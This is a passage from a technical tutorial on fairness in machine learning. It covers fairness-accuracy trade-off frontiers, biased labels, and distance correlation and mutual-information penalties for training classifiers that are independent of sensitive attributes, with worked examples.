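They split the list at random into two parts. They use one part to estimate the size of each group (and, for equality of opportunity, the share of positives in it), then compute the thresholds for a given λ from these estimates. They apply the thresholds to the other part and add up the expected errors. A person with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.3 if the rule accepts them and 0.7 if it does not. They also measure the parity gap on this second part. For demographic parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so they start with the range from zero to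 that share and repeatedly halve it until they reach the gap they want.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the list grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its length. Precise estimates are much harder to get for small groups. For demographic parity, the number of people that is enough to estimate a group's threshold to a given precision can grow with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so a group half the size may need sixteen times as many people in the list. The guarantee also covers only values of λ chosen in advance, whereas the search chooses them from the data. They acknowledge this and point out that a fixed grid of values avoids the problem.

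They tested the method on three kinds of probabilities:

- For an artificial population of normally distributed inputs, they could calculate the true probabilities.
- For the photographs in a set called CIFAR-10H, they averaged the labels that different people had given.
- For the Adult data, they used the output of a logistic regression.

Sharma and colleagues compared the estimate with four other ways of finding a frontier. Across five runs, their estimated error was consistently below that of the trained classifiers at the same level of unfairness, as a true frontier should be, and it varied least from run to run. Only MIFPO, a method that handles just demographic parity, usually gave lower errors. They explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, with no guarantee that any classifier can reach it. A developer who used MIFPO to set a target might therefore aim for an accuracy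 that no classifier can achieve.

The Adult result is less certain than the other two because the true probabilities are unknown. Suppose the logistic regression is overconfident and gives 0.9 to people of whom only 70% have label 1. The method then counts 0.1 errors for each of them instead of 0.3, which makes the whole frontier look better than it is. A regression that misses useful patterns in the inputs makes the frontier look worse than it is, since a better model could beat the supposed limit. It makes sense to check that the probabilities are calibrated within each group before using the method. Sharma and colleagues leave such noisy probabilities to future work.

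### More general goals, and equalized odds

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but some errors matter more than others to a lender or a doctor. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) let the decision maker assign any value to each combination of decision and outcome, as long as the right decision is worth more than the wrong one. The people affected can have different values, and fairness is measured by comparing the average benefit in each group. Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier still applies a separate threshold to each group.

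However, some of these thresholds give the positive decision to the people least likely to have label 1. In one of their examples, people gain 1 from a positive decision if they have label 1 and lose 1 if they have label 0, as with a treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy. The decision maker gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 0.5 from each mistaken one. At first, narrowing the gap in average benefit means treating more people in group 1 who are probably healthy. Once everyone in group 1 is treated, narrowing it further means withholding treatment from those most likely to be sick. They would gain the most from treatment, so refusing them lowers the group's average benefit with the least loss to the decision maker. A developer who looked only at the two summary numbers would not notice. This cannot happen with demographic parity, which counts a positive decision the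 same for everybody.

Wilms and Heitz also show that the position of the frontier depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group, so an auditor can judge how far a bank's classifier is from the best possible one without building a better one. Wilms and Heitz did this with the Adult data and a published training method called PF-SMG, whose classifiers do not use sex as an input. Separate thresholds for men and women on the output of a logistic regression did better at every level of the parity gap. When the researchers looked at whom the PF-SMG classifiers accepted, they found that the fairer ones in effect applied different, somewhat blurred thresholds to men and women through the other inputs.

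These results don't cover equalized odds, because it constrains two rates at once. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) covers it by measuring both usefulness and violations of equalized odds as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Usefulness is the mutual information between the output and the label. The violation is the mutual information between the output and Z among people with the same label, and it is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

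Suppose a developer has two classifiers and tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, recording the result. The coin toss is independent of the applicant, so the mixture's usefulness and violation are each the average of the two classifiers' values. Any point on a straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable. The frontier can thus only bend outwards, and each further reduction in the violation loses at least as much usefulness as the previous reduction of the same size. In Xu's experiments with about 45,000 records of bank customers, removing most of the violation lost little usefulness, but the loss rose steeply as the violation approached zero.

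Xu also gives a condition under which the loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Suppose that among people with the same label the other inputs carry no information about Z, and that every label occurs in every group. Then the most useful output that satisfies equalized odds is exactly as useful as the best one that ignores Z, and any further usefulness gained from Z violates equalized odds. Real inputs rarely meet the first requirement, but the result suggests a quick test. It involves training two ordinary classifiers, one with Z as an input and one without, and dividing the difference in usefulness by the difference in violation. Because reducing violation along the frontier loses more and more usefulness per unit, going below the violation of the classifier without Z should lose usefulness at a rate at least equal to this ratio. The test is reliable only if both classifiers are close to the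 frontier.

### When independence costs nothing

Demographic parity does not reduce accuracy when the most accurate rule already satisfies it, which happens when the same share of each group has a probability of label 1 above one half. This is always true if Z is unrelated to both the inputs and the label. Equal base rates make Zhao and Gordon's bound zero, but parity can still reduce accuracy. Suppose that 40% of each of two equally large groups have label 1, but the inputs predict the label perfectly in group 1 and not at all in group 0. The most accurate rule accepts 40% of group 1 and nobody from group 0, and is wrong about 20% of people. The most accurate way to reach parity is to also accept 40% of group 0 at random, which raises the error to 24%.

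The accuracy loss also depends on which fairness condition is imposed. If the Adult labels were perfectly predictable, demographic parity would lower accuracy by 6.4 points, while equalized odds would not lower it at all, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where equalized odds lowers accuracy and demographic parity does not. Two groups take an exam, and half of each group has label 1. People with label 1 score 4 on average in both groups. People with label 0 average 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. The standard deviation is 1 for each label in each group. The most accurate cut-offs lie halfway between the averages, at 2.5 for group 0 and 2 for group 1. Each accepts exactly half of its group, so they already satisfy demographic parity.

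These cut-offs do not satisfy equality of opportunity. They wrongly refuse 6.7% of the people with label 1 in group 0 and 2.3% in group 1, because the exam separates the labels less well in group 0. Lowering the cut-off for group 0 to 2 makes these rates equal, but it also admits 16% of the people with label 0 in that group and raises the group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the cut-off for group 1 instead increases that group's error from 2.3% to 3.7%.

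Dutta and colleagues recommend collecting more information about the group that is harder to judge. They prove that an additional input improves the separation exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing inputs lack. In their example, a second test whose averages for the two labels differ by only 1 would reduce the lowest possible error in group 0 from 6.7% to 5.7%. A developer who finds the estimated loss of accuracy too high can therefore look for better inputs before dropping the condition.

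### When independence raises accuracy

Constraints can also make a classifier more accurate, if the population or the labels that matter differ from those in the training data.

The disease classifier in the earlier example relied partly on age. In its training data, 80% of patients and 30% of healthy people were old, and it flagged 90% of old patients and 50% of young patients. We now also assume that it flags 40% of old healthy people and 10% of young healthy people, and that there are as many patients as healthy people. A second classifier satisfies equalized odds and flags 75% of patients and 20% of healthy people at every age. On data like the training data, the first classifier is right 81.5% of the time and the second 77.5%. At a clinic with the same share of patients, but where 30% of patients and 80% of healthy people are old, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 64%. The second's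 stays at 77.5% because its error rates don't depend on age. These results hold as long as the disease looks the same at a given age as it did in the training data.

Demographic parity offers no such protection. If the two groups in the made-up population exchanged their average abilities, the parity rule would be right 72.1% of the time and the unconstrained rule 68.7%, exactly the reverse of their accuracies before the exchange. But the parity rule would accept 92% of group 0 and only 50% of group 1, so its decisions would no longer be independent of group.

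The other case is biased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers a smaller group B in which labellers randomly record some true positives as negatives. Suppose the best rule would accept 100 people in B, of whom 80 would succeed. If the labellers mark half of these 80 as failures, the data show 40 successes and 60 failures, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will reject all 100. Compared with accepting them all, this makes 20 fewer errors on the recorded labels but 60 more on the true outcomes.

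Equality of opportunity prevents this. If the classifier refuses everyone in B, it must also refuse everyone in A who would succeed. Because A is three times as large and correctly labelled, this would add 180 errors, so training keeps the best rule for both groups. That rule still satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because the labelling mistakes fall at random among the successes in B, so the recorded successes are a fair sample of the real ones. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for any rate of such mislabelling below 100%, if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people. They also assume that the true base rates are equal and that the best rule is equally accurate in both groups.

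Equalized odds fails in Blum and Stangl's model because the mislabelled people whom the best rule accepts look like false positives, so the best rule appears too generous to B. They also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves successful members of B who are missing from the data, which changes the share of B that the best rule accepts. Mislabelling does not change that share, because everybody is still in the data and acceptance rates do not depend on labels. With mislabelling alone, their model implies that demographic parity recovers the best rule under the same condition as equality of opportunity.

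*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result for equality of opportunity to any population in which the most accurate classifier is itself fair and its advantage is robust. A little experimental evidence supports the broader idea that attention to fairness can help with biased labels. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), a fairness-aware way of selecting training examples raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.7% on photographs of faces with deliberately biased labels, at the higher level of bias. However, this method does not penalise dependence, and another fairness method in the same comparison reached only 72.1%.

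### Is the trade-off an artefact of biased labels?

Some researchers conclude that the trade-off comes from measuring accuracy on bad data. Dutta and colleagues make the most general argument. They prove that when a classifier loses accuracy by meeting equality of opportunity, one can always construct an ideal population in which the same classifier is the most accurate one. In the exam example, this could be a population where people with label 0 in group 0 average 0 instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then the best for both groups and satisfies the condition without losing accuracy. They argue that accuracy on data that reflect bias is the wrong measure.

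The theorem is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Such a population always exists, even if the exam is fair and the difference genuine, so its existence is no evidence that the real data are biased. Dutta and colleagues also assume that the labels are right and only the inputs are distorted, so a lender who adopts their fair cut-off will see more actual defaults. They acknowledge that the trade-off on the given data is real.

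Blum and Stangl have a stronger case, because in their model the labels are wrong and the constrained classifier does make fewer mistakes. But they assume equal base rates in the true labels, which the other side denies. Zhao and Gordon's proof applies to any labels, recorded or true, so if the true base rates differ, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction even if every label is correct. The disagreement is therefore a factual one about how much of the difference in base rates in each data set is due to mislabelling.

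One can at least check whether mislabeling plausibly explains a difference between groups. In the Adult data, suppose that women really earned more than $50,000 as often as men and that the whole difference came from positive labels recorded as negative. The census would then have listed 64% of high-earning women as earning less, since 1 − 0.113/0.310 = 0.64, and that error rate is not believable for a census. Women's lower pay may well result from discrimination, which would make it unjust, but the labels would still be correct, and a classifier trained for parity will predict those incomes less accurately. A large bias is quite believable in managers' ratings of job applicants, because those labels are opinions.

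A developer who knows how the labels became biased can also correct for the bias directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes how to express the biasing mechanism as a probabilistic model and then train for low error on the unbiased labels. This avoids assuming equal base rates but requires a believable account of the mechanism. Without one, the developer can still compute the frontier twice, once with the recorded labels and once after correcting the probabilities for the largest amount of mislabelling that seems credible. If parity greatly reduces accuracy in both cases, biased labels are not the explanation.

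## Penalising dependence with distance correlation

Training for independence requires a measure of dependence that is differentiable and computable from a batch of examples. Distance correlation meets both requirements, and it is zero only when two variables are independent. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced it as a statistical test in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, and Kasieczka and Shih later used it as a training penalty in particle physics.

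### The definition

Ordinary covariance (the average of the product SZ minus the product of the two averages), like Pearson's coefficient, misses a V-shaped relation. One remedy is to transform Z first. For example, cos Z has the same value at −1 and 1 but a different value at 0, so it correlates with a V-shaped score. Distance covariance applies this idea to waves of every frequency at once.

For frequencies t and u, let

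f_S(t) = E[exp(itS)], f_Z(u) = E[exp(iuZ)] and f_SZ(t, u) = E[exp(itS + iuZ)],

where E is the average over the population and exp(ix) = cos x + i sin x. Statisticians call these characteristic functions. The squared distance covariance is

dCov²(S, Z) = (1/π²) ∫∫ |f_SZ(t, u) − f_S(t) f_Z(u)|² / (t²u²) dt du.

The difference between the bars is the covariance of a wave in S with a wave in Z. If S and Z are independent, this covariance is zero at every pair of frequencies, so the integral is zero. Conversely, if the integral is zero, the difference must be zero everywhere, because the integrand is never negative and the characteristic functions are continuous. Since a characteristic function determines its distribution, the joint distribution of S and Z is then the product of their separate distributions, so S and Z are independent.

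Székely and colleagues show that if the weights had a finite total, the normalised measure would approach the square of Pearson's coefficient as both variables were scaled down. Dependent variables with zero correlation could then get a value close to zero. Dividing by t²u² avoids this, makes the normalised measure independent of the units, and leads to a formula without an integral.

### The same quantity from distances

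Averaged over all frequencies with these weights, 1 − cos(tx) gives exactly the distance |x|. Applying this to each term turns the waves into distances:

dCov²(S, Z) = E[|S − S′| |Z − Z′|] + E|S − S′| E|Z − Z′| − 2E[|S − S′| |Z − Z″|].

Here (S, Z), (S′, Z′) and (S″, Z″) belong to three people picked independently. The last term compares the first person's score with the second person's, but the first person's Z with the third person's. If S and Z are independent, the expectations in all three terms equal E|S − S′| E|Z − Z′|, so the terms cancel because their coefficients are 1, 1 and −2.

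For two groups, this formula has a direct connection to the parity gap. The distance between two scores is the length of the range of thresholds that would separate them, so one can calculate the distance covariance one threshold at a time and add up the results. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the groups make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the population, then

dCov²(S, Z) = 4π₀²π₁² × (the squared parity gap, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1).

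In the earlier example with zero correlation, everyone in group 0 scored 0.5, while half of group 1 scored 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The parity gap is 50 points at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so the average squared gap is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. With equally large groups, the squared distance covariance is 0.05.

### Calculating it by hand

For a sample of n examples, the calculation has four steps:

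1. Write down the distance between every two values of Z, and likewise for S. This gives two tables with n rows and n columns.
2. Double-centre each table: from each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. Every row and column now sums to zero.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the n² products. This is the squared distance covariance.
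4. Do the same with each table and itself to get the two squared distance variances. Divide the squared distance covariance by the square root of their product. This is the squared distance correlation.

A centred entry is positive when two examples are further apart than usual for those two, and negative when they are closer. The average product is therefore large if pairs that are unusually far apart in Z also tend to be so in score.

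Let Z = (−1, 0, 1) be the masses and S = (1, 0, 1) the scores of the three jets from the first section, which had masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV. The units are simpler and high and low scores are swapped, but neither change affects distance correlation. Pearson's correlation between Z and S is 0.

The distances in Z have row averages of 1, 2/3 and 1 and an overall average of 8/9. The distances in S have row averages of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an overall average of 4/9. For instance, the centred distance in Z between the first two examples is 1 − 1 − 2/3 + 8/9 = 2/9.

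| Examples | Distance in Z | Centred | Distance in S | Centred | Product | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 | 2 |

The nine products add up to 72/81, so the squared distance covariance is 8/81. The squared distance variances are 40/81 for Z and 16/81 for S. The squared distance correlation is

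(8/81) / √(40/81 × 16/81) = 8/√640 ≈ 0.316.

The distance correlation is the square root of this, about 0.56. Some authors report the square instead, and some use the same name for both, so comparing values from two papers requires checking which one each reports.

### Reading the value

For two yes-or-no variables, distance correlation equals the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient. For two normally distributed variables, it is slightly smaller. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a distance correlation of 0.45.

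Distance correlation can be low even when the dependence is strong. Suppose Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score alternates between 0 and 1 across ten equal bands of Z. Z then determines the score completely, but the squared distance correlation is only 0.03. With two bands, it is 0.79. The value falls because dividing by t²u² gives little weight to high frequencies, which make up most of a rapidly alternating pattern. This matters to physicists in particular, because a narrow bump in the background is also a high-frequency pattern.

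The evidence from statistical tests is similarly mixed. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) reports that tests based on distance covariance were better than older tests at detecting relations that both rise and fall. But in *Robust Distance Covariance*, Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) simulated points scattered around a circle. For this shape, ordinary distance correlation needed larger samples than for the others they highlighted, and it did worse than three modified versions.

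### The training loss

Kasieczka and Shih add the squared distance correlation to the ordinary loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × dCor²(S, Z | Y = 0).

The condition Y = 0 restricts the penalty to the background jets in each batch, because physicists have to estimate the mass distribution of those jets. Calculating the penalty from every example instead trains for demographic parity, and calculating it only from examples with label 1 trains for equality of opportunity. For equalized odds, one calculates the penalty separately for each label and adds the two results.

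The selection also reduces the number of examples used to compute each penalty. Kasieczka and Shih used batches of 2,048 jets, but only 110,000 of their 360,000 training jets were background, so a randomly drawn batch would contain about 630 background jets.

They trained for 200 passes through the data and tried values of λ from 0 to 600 for a small network and from 0 to 250 for one trained on jet images. These values are large because the penalty is small near independence. At λ = 600, a squared distance correlation of 0.001 adds 0.6 to the loss, almost as much as the cross-entropy of guessing 50% every time (0.69).

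### How the penalty moves the scores

The gradient is easiest to understand for the squared distance covariance, before normalisation. Let A be the centred table for Z, with an entry A_kl for each pair of examples. Because its rows and columns sum to zero, centring the score distances makes no difference to the sum of products, so

dCov² = (1/n²) Σ A_kl |s_k − s_l|.

The derivative with respect to one score is then

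(2/n²) Σ A_kl sign(s_k − s_l),

where the sum runs over all other examples l, and the sign is 1, −1 or, for equal scores, 0. Training moves each score against its derivative. If two examples are unusually far apart in Z, this brings their scores closer together. If they are unusually close in Z, it moves their scores further apart. The strength of the effect depends on how unusual the distance in Z is, but not on how far apart the two scores already are.

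In the hand calculation, the derivative is −8/81 for the middle example and 4/81 for each of the others. A training step therefore raises the middle score and lowers the outer two, which flattens the V.

But the squared distance covariance also falls when all the scores move closer together. Multiplying every score by 0.1 reduces it to a tenth of its value, although a threshold a tenth as high would still accept the same jets. Normalisation prevents this because it divides by a measure of the scores' spread, which shrinks by the same factor. Kasieczka and Shih say they normalise so that the penalty has the same strength whatever the scale of the scores.

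As a result, the normalised penalty changes only when the pattern of scores changes. With three jets of different masses, the lowest value for scores that are not all equal is 0.316. With more jets, scores can vary and still be independent of mass. Suppose there are two jets at each of the three masses, with scores of 1 and 1, 0 and 0, and 1 and 1. The value is still 0.316. Raising the score of one jet at the middle mass to 1 reduces it to 0.126. If one jet at each mass scores 1 and the other 0, the value is zero, and the classifier can still use its other inputs to rank the jets within each mass.

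Normalisation can also make the gradient erratic when all scores in a batch are nearly equal, because the calculation then divides one tiny number by another. Kasieczka and Shih found that their relatively large batches helped with numerical stability.

### Batch size, bias and memory

In a finite sample, the estimate is above zero on average even when the variables are independent. Shuffling the scores among the three jets breaks any real connection with mass, yet the average squared distance covariance over all possible orders is 16/81, twice the value in the original order. A value of 0.316 from three examples is therefore no evidence of dependence. It would be evidence only if the same pattern held across a large sample.

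The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size. For independent, normally distributed variables, a limit that Székely and colleagues derive implies an average squared distance correlation of about 3.2/n, which is 0.03 for a batch of 100 and 0.0015 for a batch of 2,048. A real Pearson correlation of 0.1 would contribute 0.008, so in the smaller batch the bias is four times as large as that contribution.

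Zhen, Meng and colleagues describe an unbiased version in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*. It sets the diagonal of each centred table to zero, divides the row sums by n − 2 instead of n and the overall sum by (n − 1)(n − 2), and divides the final sum of products by n(n − 3). Its estimates can be negative. Kasieczka and Shih found no practical benefit from it with their batches, but it is a sensible choice for small batches.

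Larger batches need more memory, because each table has n² entries for a batch of n examples. A table for 2,048 examples takes about 17 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, and one for 100,000 examples takes 40 gigabytes. The penalty therefore has to be calculated batch by batch during training. Faster algorithms can calculate the distance correlation between two single variables on a whole test set without building the full tables.

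The exponent of the distances is also adjustable. Replacing |x| with |x|^α preserves the guarantee of independence for any α between 0 and 2, but at α = 2 the measure becomes the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient and loses the guarantee. Kasieczka and Shih used α = 1, as nearly everyone does.

### Weights, categories and several sensitive variables

Training data are often weighted. Kasieczka and Shih, for instance, weighted their jets so that signal and background had the same flat distribution of momentum across the beam. The penalty then has to use the same weights, or it will enforce independence in a different population from the one the classifier is trained on. This only requires replacing each average in the formula with a weighted average.

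Categories must be coded so that the distances between them make sense. If a developer numbers three ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3, the first group is twice as far from the third as from the second, even though the numbering is arbitrary. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each category as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that category's position, so any two groups are equally far apart.

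When there are several sensitive variables, penalising dependence on each one separately can miss dependence on their combination. Suppose men in group A and women in group B all score 1, while women in group A and men in group B all score 0. If the four subgroups are equally large, the score is independent of sex and independent of group, so separate penalties for sex and group would both be zero. Lee and colleagues instead combine the variables into one list and calculate the distance covariance between the score and that list. In this example, the squared distance correlation between the score and the pair (sex, group) is 0.28. Independence from the pair also guarantees independence from each variable alone.

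They also tested an existing measure called joint distance covariance, but it relies on stronger assumptions, which can fail when the sensitive variables depend on each other. The single list is simpler, but the units matter. If it contains age in years, a difference of 30 years will outweigh a difference of sex, so the developer should first rescale the variables to a similar spread.

Coarse categories can also hide gaps. On the COMPAS data, Lee and colleagues first penalised only the dependence on whether a defendant was white. This reduced the difference between white and non-white defendants but left differences between the sexes and among the other ethnic groups. Penalising dependence on sex and detailed ethnicity together brought all the subgroups' average predictions close to each other.

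### Independence among people with the same label

Equalized odds requires independence within each label. With a label of 0 or 1, the developer can split the batch by label, as described above, but must then decide how much weight to give each label. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) weights each label by the fourth power of its share of the population. The penalty is still zero only when the condition holds for every label, but it almost ignores rare labels. If 10% of people have label 1, that label gets only 0.015% of the weight. The fourth power comes from earlier statistical work, and *Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) also uses it, for computational reasons. For predicting a rare disease or default, equal weights are a better starting point.

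Splitting does not work when the outcome is continuous, such as a blood pressure, because hardly any two people have exactly the same value. Kavak and colleagues instead compare each person with people whose outcomes are similar. They go through the batch and treat each example i in turn as a reference. Every example k gets a weight

w_ik = K(y_i, y_k) / Σ_l K(y_i, y_l).

K is a kernel, a function that is largest when two outcomes are equal and falls as the difference between them grows. A common choice is exp(−(y − y′)²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. The penalty is the average of the weighted distance correlations calculated for each reference example.

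The bandwidth affects which condition the classifier learns. With labels of 0 and 1 and a bandwidth of 1, examples with the opposite label count 61% as much as those with the same label, so the penalty is a mixture of equalized odds and demographic parity. At 0.1, examples with the opposite label have practically no weight. But for a continuous outcome, a very narrow bandwidth leaves each example with few neighbours, which increases the bias. In the extreme case, each example's only neighbour is itself, so all the distances are zero and the penalty disappears. Kavak and colleagues searched over six bandwidths from 0.001 to 1, combined with six values of λ from 0.1 to 10.

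### Reducing the memory from cubic to quadratic

Calculating this penalty directly takes too much memory for large batches. The centring depends on the weights, which differ between reference examples, so each of the n references needs its own two centred tables, one for the scores and one for Z, with n² entries each. Across all references, that makes n³ entries for the scores and another n³ for Z. With a batch of 1,024, each set of n³ entries takes 4.3 gigabytes, and training also has to store intermediate results for the gradient.

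One solution of Kavak and colleagues is to use only some of the examples as references, chosen at random. They used 20% of each batch. The other, called the single-shot form, gives the exact result without ever building the centred tables. It uses the formula with three terms, which also holds with weights. Let a_kl be the distances between the scores and b_kl the distances in Z. For reference i, the squared distance covariance is T₁ + T₂ − 2T₃, where

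- T₁ = Σ_k Σ_l w_ik w_il a_kl b_kl
- T₂ = (Σ_k Σ_l w_ik w_il a_kl) × (Σ_k Σ_l w_ik w_il b_kl)
- T₃ = Σ_k w_ik (Σ_l w_il a_kl) (Σ_m w_im b_km).

T₃ can be computed without a separate sum over three indices for every reference, because each inner sum is a weighted row average. Multiplying the table of weights by each table of distances gives these averages for all references at once, in a table of n² entries. The software then multiplies the two tables of averages entry by entry, applies the weights and adds up each row. It computes T₁ and T₂ the same way. The number of multiplications still grows with n³, but graphics processors do them very quickly.

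The direct calculation failed with batches of 1,024 on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The single-shot form took 29 seconds per pass through a set of face photographs, about as long as the fastest competing methods. Anyone reusing the code should check that they have the final version, because Kavak and colleagues found an error in their original single-shot formula and code while preparing the paper for publication.

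With only two labels and a narrow bandwidth, the weighting is unnecessary. All examples with the same label have the same weights and therefore the same local result, so splitting the batch by label gives the same answer with two calculations instead of n.

### Penalising a representation

Distance correlation is defined for pairs of vectors of any dimension, even when the two dimensions differ, so it can also measure the dependence between Z and a network's internal features. *Deep Fair Learning* and *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) both use it this way. The latter also pushes the features towards a standard normal distribution and trains them to keep the information needed for the prediction.

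Huang and Liu describe two earlier methods, FairDisCo and Dist-Fair, that penalise distance covariance in representations. FairDisCo calculates the population value from a formula that assumes normally distributed features, so its result may be wrong when they are not. Huang and Liu avoid this assumption by using the sample calculation, which they apply to predictions rather than representations.

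The bias is a bigger concern for representations than for a single score, so the unbiased version is more useful for them. When a representation has several hundred loosely related features, all examples are about equally far from each other. The average distance is then large compared with the distance variance, which increases the bias for a given batch size.

*Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) uses distance correlation to keep different parts of a representation independent of each other, in order to isolate information about the sensitive variable. But its formula compares only features in the same position, such as the first feature of one part with the first feature of another. The total can therefore be zero even if the first feature of one part depends on the second feature of the other.

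### Extreme values

Leyder and colleagues show that distance correlation is only partly robust to outliers, although some researchers have described it as naturally robust. As the share of outliers at any given point shrinks towards zero, their effect divided by that share stays below a fixed limit, however far out the point lies. But any fixed share of outliers, however small, can dominate the result if they are extreme enough, even in an infinitely large population. In a finite sample, a single case that is extreme enough in both variables brings the distance correlation close to 1, even when the variables are independent.

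A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, so an outlier in the sensitive variable can hide dependence instead of exaggerating it. Suppose a developer penalises dependence on wealth, and a batch of 1,000 people includes one billionaire. Compared with the billionaire, the others all have practically the same wealth, so the penalty measures little more than whether the billionaire's score is unusual. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance correlation cannot be much above 0.003, even if wealth fully determines the other 999 scores. The penalty then does almost nothing to remove the dependence during training. This is less of a problem for jet mass in Kasieczka and Shih's work, because they kept only jets with masses between 50 and 300 GeV.

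The simplest remedy is to replace each value of Z with its rank before training. This keeps the values in the same order, so if the score is independent of the ranks, it is also independent of the original values. Leyder and colleagues propose a different transformation, which places each value on one of two loops in a plane, with the most extreme values returning towards the centre. In their simulations, outliers affected distance correlation even less with this transformation than with ranks. Both transformations give less weight to the tails, so a developer concerned about the very richest or oldest people should also check them separately.

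## Other penalties and what each one measures

Distance correlation is one of several measures of the dependence between the score S and the sensitive variable Z. They differ mainly in what a value of zero guarantees. A zero on the weakest means only that the groups have equal average scores, while a zero on the strongest means that their whole score distributions are equal. One penalty that physicists use is designed to leave some dependence in place. The formulas here are for demographic parity. As before, computing them separately for each label adapts them to equalized odds.

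### Average scores and covariance

The parity gap itself makes a poor penalty, because decisions provide no gradient. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a common way around this, which is to replace each decision in the formula with the output behind it. The penalty is then the difference between the groups' average scores:

D = |s̄₁ − s̄₀|.

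For a continuous Z, the counterpart is the covariance in the batch:

D = |(1/n) Σ (s_i − s̄)(z_i − z̄)|.

With two groups coded as 0 and 1, the covariance is just the difference in averages multiplied by both groups' shares.

These penalties take very little computation, but a value of zero does not guarantee independence. They miss the dependence in both earlier examples with zero correlation: the two groups with the same average score and the three jets whose scores formed a V. Kavak and colleagues consider linear measures insufficient for neural networks, which can easily learn such patterns.

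*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) adds a constraint that matches the variances of the two groups' scores as well as their averages. This detects the difference between the groups in the earlier example, whose variances are 0 and 0.16, but it misses differences between groups whose averages and variances both match. Suppose that half of group 0 scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7, while 80% of group 1 scores 0.4 and 20% scores 0.9. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1.

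### Mutual information

The mutual information between S and Z is

I(S; Z) = Σ p(s, z) ln [p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z))],

which is zero only when they are independent. Estimating it for a continuous score requires the density of the scores in each group, though, and the best-known penalties avoid this in a way that loses the guarantee.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, treat the score as the probability of a positive decision, as if the classifier tossed a weighted coin for each person. They then estimate the mutual information between the result of the toss and the person's group. This only requires the average score s̄_z in each group and the overall average s̄:

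D = Σ_z π_z [s̄_z ln(s̄_z / s̄) + (1 − s̄_z) ln((1 − s̄_z) / (1 − s̄))],

where π_z is the group's share of the batch. Since the formula contains nothing but averages, it is zero whenever the averages agree, and it misses the same cases as the simple difference.

When the group averages are close, this penalty is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, so its gradient shrinks as they converge, while the gradient of the absolute difference stays the same size until the gap closes. For two equally large groups with averages near 0.5, a difference of 10 points gives a penalty of 0.005, and a difference of 5 points gives about a quarter of that.

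Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues later identified the weakness in their own penalty in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (2018). The penalty makes labels independent of the group when they are drawn at random from the model's probabilities, but a real classifier applies a threshold to those probabilities, which may also be wrong. Modifying the method to make the actual decisions independent greatly improved its fairness. However, actual decisions again provide no gradient.

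Xu proposes a similar penalty for equalized odds, based on the mutual information between the output and Z among people with the same label. For each label and group, it averages the predicted probabilities and measures how far this average is from the average for everyone with that label. With a yes-or-no label, a value of zero again means only that the average scores match. The penalty is more useful when there are many classes, because it then compares an average probability for each class. Xu used it when predicting 20 occupations for people in nine groups. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, also builds on the prejudice remover to handle many classes and combinations of sensitive attributes.

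Many classes and groups increase the bias, however. If K_Y, K_U and K_Z are the numbers of labels, possible outputs and groups, then for a large batch of n examples the estimate is too high by about

K_Y (K_U − 1)(K_Z − 1) / 2n.

With two of each and a batch of 1,024, this is 0.001. With 20 occupations and nine groups, it is 1.5, which is large because the true value cannot exceed 2.2. The formula is not accurate with so few examples per combination. Xu also derives it for single outputs, which vary more than the probabilities that the penalty averages. Still, it shows that a problem with this many occupations and groups needs far larger batches.

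Xu divides the penalty and the classification loss by the size of their respective gradients before adding them, which keeps the penalty from fading or dominating. The penalty weight λ then sets the balance between two terms of comparable strength.

### Kernel measures

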